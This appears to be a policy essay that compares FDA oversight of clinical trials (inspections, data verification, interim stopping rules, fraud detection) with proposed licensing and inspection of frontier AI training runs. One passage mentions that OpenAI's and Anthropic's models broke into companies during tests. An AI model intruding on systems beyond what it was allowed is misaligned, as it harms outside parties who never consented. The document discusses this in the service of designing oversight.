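1. The company, or "sponsor", applies to start testing the drug on people. The application includes the protocol, which fixes in advance who may take part, what treatment they get and how the trial will measure success. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* treats this as an exemption, which lets the sponsor ship a drug that it may not yet sell.
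2. The FDA has 30 days to object by imposing a "clinical hold". If it does nothing, the trial may begin. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, no doctor may give the drug to a patient before the application takes effect.
3. An ethics committee approves the trial and reconsiders it at least once a year. The doctor in charge at each site, known as the investigator, signs a promise to follow the protocol, obtain patients' consent and report unexpected harm.
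4. During the trial, monitors working for the sponsor check that the sites follow the protocol and report their data correctly.
5. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians looks at interim results. Often neither the patients, their doctors nor the sponsor know who is getting the drug. The committee can see the results for each group, so it can notice if more people are dying on the drug.
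6. The sponsor reports serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening.
7. After the trials, the sponsor applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA reviews the data, inspects a few of the sites, and aims to finish within about ten months.

The FDA told the inspector general that the most important step in protecting patients was its review of the protocol before anyone takes the drug. The agency explained in its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its rules on clinical holds had to suit this review process, which gives reviewers little time to decide.

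The standard for conducting trials is an international guideline on "good clinical practice", ICH E6. The core of the current version, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025 (EMA, *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*), and FDA (2025) published it as final guidance that September. A further annex, on newer designs such as trials that patients join from home, will apply in the EU from January 2027. Under E6(R3), sponsors should identify the factors that are critical to a trial's quality, plan for them from the start, and match their checking to the risk. A sponsor can therefore concentrate its checks on consent, dosing and the main outcome instead of checking every entry equally.

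### How little the FDA observes

The FDA may inspect anyone who conducts a trial, but no law requires it to. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that reviewers generally pick three to five investigators to inspect per application, out of dozens or hundreds. A software tool ranks the candidates by 23 risk factors, such as the number of patients, deaths and complaints. *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* looked at 55 drugs for which both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had carried out inspections. The FDA inspected a median of four investigators per drug, and the European agency inspected a median of two.

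The inspector general estimated the FDA's overall coverage for 2000 to 2005. Sponsors had filed 15,268 applications to start trials, and trials in a sample averaged 23 sites, which gives about 350,000 sites. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022) reports more recent figures for individual COVID-19 products, which the medical journal *The BMJ* obtained from regulatory documents.

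| Trials | Sites | Inspected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, biological products and devices, 2000–2005 | About 350,000 | 2,855 | 0.8% |
| Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine | 153 | 9 | 5.9% |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 99 | 10 | 10.1% |
| Remdesivir, an antiviral drug | 73 | 5 | 6.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the first includes trials of products that never came close to approval, while the others cover products that the FDA was about to decide on. Nobody can calculate an up-to-date overall share, because the FDA has no complete list of trial sites. One partial database lists more than 350,000 investigators, and the agency had about 100 inspectors for this work at the time of the GAO report.

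Even on site, an inspector rarely sees a trial in progress. GAO estimates that 77% of inspections support a pending application, and the research is generally over by then. According to the inspector general, inspections to verify data usually took place two to three years after the trial ended. The inspector reads consent forms, patient records and drug inventories, and questions the staff. In the terms used for training runs, the FDA receives declared evidence from the sponsor, corroborates a small part of it with the sites' records, and observes almost none of the treatment.

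These visits rarely find serious problems. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, three FDA officials (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023, of which 9 (0.3%) ended in the most severe category. Inspectors recommended that category for 26 sites, but reviewers at headquarters agreed in only 8 cases. Most of the severe findings came from "for cause" inspections, which follow a complaint or a report of trouble. The FDA normally announces routine visits but not for-cause ones.

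The rate is higher when for-cause visits are included. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of investigators, of which 15 (2.5%) required official action. A low rate could mean that most sites are honest and careful, or that announced visits miss many problems. The inspectors GAO interviewed were frustrated that problems they found, such as failure to follow the protocol, did not lead to more severe ratings.

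### Comparing reported data with patient records

Sponsors do far more checking than the FDA. Their traditional method is source data verification, in which a monitor compares the data a site reported with the original patient records. If the hospital chart dates a patient's recovery to 9 March and the trial database has 6 March, the monitor asks the site to correct the database. Source data verification can take up to 30% of a trial's budget, according to research cited in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

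Abbasi and colleagues had an unusual chance to measure the benefit of spending money on traditional verification. Their I-SPY COVID trial tested 11 treatments on 1,111 severely ill patients. Because monitors couldn't visit hospitals during the pandemic, the trial relied on a short daily checklist, automatic transfer of some hospital data and central review. After all the treatment groups had closed, one of the funders insisted on traditional verification for 333 patients.

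The monitors changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. No patient's recorded outcome changed between recovery and death, but the recorded day of recovery changed for nine patients, typically by two days. The monitors also added two previously unrecorded side effects. None of these changes altered the trial's conclusions. The check took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, about $4,900 per changed field.

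Other studies found more errors, depending on how the sites collected the data and what the researchers counted:

- *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, an older review, found an average of 976 errors per 10,000 fields in 42 articles that compared databases with original records. Most of these articles were about patient registries, which are usually less tightly controlled than trials.
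- In a Japanese study, *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, errors that only a comparison with the original records could reveal made up 2.1% of the critical data.
- *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a cancer trial in which monitors spent 594 days at 63 sites and raised 3,253 queries. A separate check of 7,686 key data points found 36 errors, 30 of them in reports of serious side effects.

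In the cancer trial, the overall error rate was low, but the errors clustered in the safety data. That favours checking the most important data thoroughly and the rest lightly. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* by randomly assigning trial sites to risk-adapted or extensive on-site monitoring. The lighter, risk-adapted monitoring was no worse, within the margin the researchers allowed. They also point out that monitors who concentrated on comparing entries often overlooked systematic problems in how a site ran the trial.

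Honest, well-run teams in these studies still got some entries wrong, so a licensing authority shouldn't treat a small mismatch between a developer's report and its logs as a violation. Checking every entry also isn't worth the effort when the main danger is carelessness. But the studies mostly measured honest mistakes. Comparing a report with the patient's chart won't catch a doctor who invented both, because the two will match.

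### The doctor with the most patients

The trial of the antibiotic Ketek shows how such a fraud can come to light. In the early 2000s, the drug company Aventis tested Ketek on more than 24,000 people through doctors' practices across the United States. A doctor in Alabama enrolled over 400 of them, more than any other doctor. A routine FDA inspection of the practice uncovered fabricated enrolments, according to a 2007 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by David Ross, who had reviewed the drug for the FDA. The doctor was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors then visited nine other sites with many patients and found serious violations there too.

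A monitor from the company that Aventis had hired to oversee the sites told a congressional committee in 2008 that she had suspected fraud months before the FDA arrived and had raised the alarm. Aventis maintained that it had not recognised the problems as fraud. The monitors had done their job, but they reported to a company that needed the trial to succeed.

The FDA found the fabrication because it looked closely at a site with unusual numbers, and its ranking tool now looks for such sites systematically. The agency would have been much less likely to inspect a doctor who invented 15 patients instead of 400. For smaller frauds, it depends more on tips. GAO reports that the FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 referrals a year about possible breaches, mostly from ethics committees but also from whistleblowers and the public. Some tips remain unproven, such as the whistleblower Brook Jackson's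 complaint about misconduct at three trial sites, which the *BMJ* investigation discusses.

### When to stop a trial early

Each time a data monitoring committee checks a trial's results, it has another chance to mistake a random difference for an effect of the drug. Researchers usually accept a result if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the drug has no effect. If the committee applies this standard halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. With five looks, it is about 14%. Researchers therefore set a stricter standard for the early looks and write it into the plan before the trial starts.

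In a trial of 1,000 patients, half on a drug and half on a placebo, the committee might review interim results once, after 500 patients. Under the commonly used O'Brien-Fleming rule, it would recommend stopping then only if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than about 0.5% of the time. The final analysis would use a limit of 4.8%, which keeps the overall risk of a false success across both analyses at 5%.

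| Deaths among 250 patients on placebo | Deaths among 250 patients on the drug | Probability of a difference this large by chance | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | About 3% | Continue |
| 50 | 25 | About 0.2% | Stop, because the drug works |

After 32 deaths in the trial, the drug looks good and would pass the usual 5% test, but the committee lets the trial continue. If the drug seemed to be killing people, most committees would stop the trial on weaker evidence, because stopping by mistake would harm fewer patients than continuing by mistake.

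A licence could contain a similar rule for tests at checkpoints, with a score that triggers a pause. As in a clinical trial, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per test, but such a strict threshold would also miss more dangerous models. It would probably be better to accept the false alarms and limit the disruption they cause. The first alarm could lead to a pause of a few days and a second, more thorough test, and the run would end only if that test confirmed the result.

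### Practices worth copying

The protocol is the easiest part to transfer. A developer could file the planned compute, data sources, tests and pass marks before the run, so that it couldn't later choose the tests with the best results. But training plans change more often than trial protocols, and a developer may have good reasons to add data or return to an earlier checkpoint, so the licence would need a procedure for amendments, like the one for small changes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

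The 30-day wait is harder to copy. A drug trial can go ahead if the regulator doesn't object within that time, which protects sponsors from a slow agency. Under the same rule, an overloaded AI authority would approve training runs it had no time to review. If each run needed explicit approval instead, the developer would pay for the delay. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 32,000 chips costs about $46 million a month. But the developer could use the chips for other work while it waited, or apply at the design stage, before it needed them.

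An authority should also copy the drug-trial rules that require original records to be kept. In the cancer trial that took 594 days to verify, the notes of 12 of the 456 patients could no longer be retrieved. GAO found a bigger gap in the rules for a common type of study behind generic drugs. Those rules don't require keeping the records or following the protocol, which limited the FDA's ability to cite serious failings. For a training run, the equivalent records are the logs, data and checkpoints. A developer required to keep them could not explain their absence as routine deletion.

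FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that American law now explicitly requires trial sites to give inspectors access to all relevant paper and electronic records, the electronic systems "used to hold, analyze, process, or transfer that information", and the facilities and equipment that produced the information. A licence with this wording would cover a developer's error logs, data stores and training cluster. The EU's provisions on access to a model don't clearly cover these.

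In-person inspections also seem to work better than requests for documents. During the pandemic, the FDA replaced some visits with remote assessments. Of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed, nine preferred to go on site and none preferred to work remotely. Some had noticed that the delay between a request and the reply gave a site time to edit documents or write new ones. An AI authority could have an advantage over the FDA here, because it could detect any later change to a developer's logs if the developer had filed cryptographic fingerprints of them during the run.

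An AI authority could also inspect every licensed run, since there are only five to ten frontier developers, whereas the FDA can't visit hundreds of thousands of doctors, many of whom take part in only one study. Besides sampling each run at random, the authority could follow up tips and odd results, as the FDA does with its for-cause visits. It should also publish its findings. Medical Xpress' *Problem FDA inspection findings in trials seldom reflected in medical literature* (2015) reports that journal articles about a trial rarely mention the problems FDA inspectors found in it. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need to know if inspectors had doubted the model's test results.

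A committee independent of the developer could read the checkpoint results and apply the stopping rule. In I-SPY COVID, the trial's monitoring committee met every two weeks and had an online display that compared side effects and laboratory results between treated and untreated patients, but it could only make recommendations to the sponsor. An AI committee should send its recommendations to the developer and the authority at the same time, or the developer could ignore them without anyone outside knowing. Keeping interim results from the developer, as in a blinded trial, would hardly work, because its engineers need them to steer the training.

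Personal responsibility also has a clear equivalent in AI training. The investigator's signed statement includes a warning that a wilfully false answer is a crime, and the FDA can bar an investigator from future trials, though it rarely does. Of 348 inspections with serious findings between 2000 and 2005, 70% led to a warning letter and 8% to a disqualification letter, according to the inspector general. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that all ten warning letters it counted for 2025 went to investigators.

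An AI licence could name one person who signs for the compute figure, one for the data and one for the test results. Each should be senior enough to stop the run. FDA officials told the inspector general that they could act only against the investigator, even when a colleague had caused the problem. A similar rule for AI could leave a junior engineer answerable for a decision the chief executive made.

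### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of a trial's records come from people who don't work for the sponsor. The hospital keeps the charts, a laboratory may keep the blood results, and the patients know whether they took part. To fake a trial, a sponsor would need the help of many separate institutions. An AI developer, by contrast, holds most of the records of its own training run, and no cloud company or data contractor can offer evidence as direct as a patient's statement that she never received the drug.

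Trials also have endpoints agreed on beforehand, such as the number of patients alive after 28 days, but no comparable measure exists for whether a model is safe. A drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs because its patients resemble those who will take the drug later. People evaluating a model have no such representative sample of how millions of users, or the model itself, will use its abilities.

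The FDA's strongest leverage is its control over sales. An unapproved drug earns its maker almost nothing, so the company has a strong reason to give the agency the evidence it wants. But an AI developer can use an unapproved model internally as soon as training ends, to write software and help build the next model. The longer internal use stays worthwhile, the less the developer loses by waiting for approval. A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen experimental drug. A drug thief still has to manufacture the drug and find patients, while someone who steals a model's weights only needs enough chips to run it.

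The people at risk are also different. Trial patients have agreed to take part, and their doctors can stop the treatment. The companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests had not agreed to be involved. A licence that protected only the model's eventual customers would not cover outsiders like these.

### An FDA for AI?

*Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed case for regulating frontier AI in this way. It begins with an American company that sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress required companies from 1938 to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required them to show that the drug works. The paper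 argues that AI is at a similar point to medicine before 1937, and that this time government should act before a disaster happens.

Its scheme borrows more from aircraft certification than from the FDA. A developer planning a run above a compute threshold would apply for a training authorisation, submitting a timetable, estimates of the model's abilities and proof of agreed security measures. During the monitored run, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments, and a model that met every requirement would get a permit with conditions on its use.

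The case for the scheme is that only a few models need regulating, their development follows a fairly standard sequence, and developers know much more about their models than the government does. *Certified Safe* cites the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, among public supporters of approval regulation. It lists unauthorised use inside the company as a major challenge, along with writing a complete set of requirements, designing reliable experiments for them, choosing a threshold and keeping the burden on developers low. Because models could be stolen or used secretly, it recommends that regulation start early in development and continue after release.

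Requirements written during training can cover abilities that nobody may have predicted. But writing them then gives up much of the value of a protocol, because both sides could negotiate the pass marks after seeing how the model performs. A compromise would be to fix a minimum list before the run and let the regulator add to it but not remove anything.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell gave the idea a more sceptical examination in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote a standard history of the FDA's power. They argue that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if lawmakers applied it in a simple form, for four reasons:

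- It is hard to define the product. A pill has a fixed formula, while a developer can retrain a model or change the software around it every week.
- The uncertainty is deeper. For many possible harms from AI, nobody can give a reasonable estimate of the probability, so a regulator can't weigh them against the benefits as it would with a side effect.
- The risks can spread beyond the person who uses the product.
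- Many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may run it, so it isn't obvious whose application the regulator should judge.

These objections are strongest against a single yes-or-no decision on a finished model. They are weaker against a training licence, which covers a specific run by a specific company, although uncertainty about harms affects the decision to grant one just as much. Carpenter and Ezell leave room for approval regulation because they expect that experience with other AI rules and better testing methods could overcome some of the problems. That suggests starting with reporting and inspection and adding approval later.

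Free-market critics such as the think tank CEI object to the licence itself, and a large developer can afford a long application more easily than a new developer can. *Certified Safe* proposes to address this by keeping the paperwork short and limiting the scheme to the largest training runs. That would protect most small companies today, but a threshold low enough to catch efficient, dangerous models would require many of them to get a licence.

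Funding also affects what a regulator inspects. Drug companies pay fees that fund part of the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. GAO reports that when the FDA is short of inspectors, it prioritizes visits tied to these deadlines and postpones routine checks on the ethics committees that oversee trials in progress. An AI authority that relied on developers' fees and promised quick release decisions would have the same reason to send its few experts to finished models first and postpone inspections of training runs in progress.
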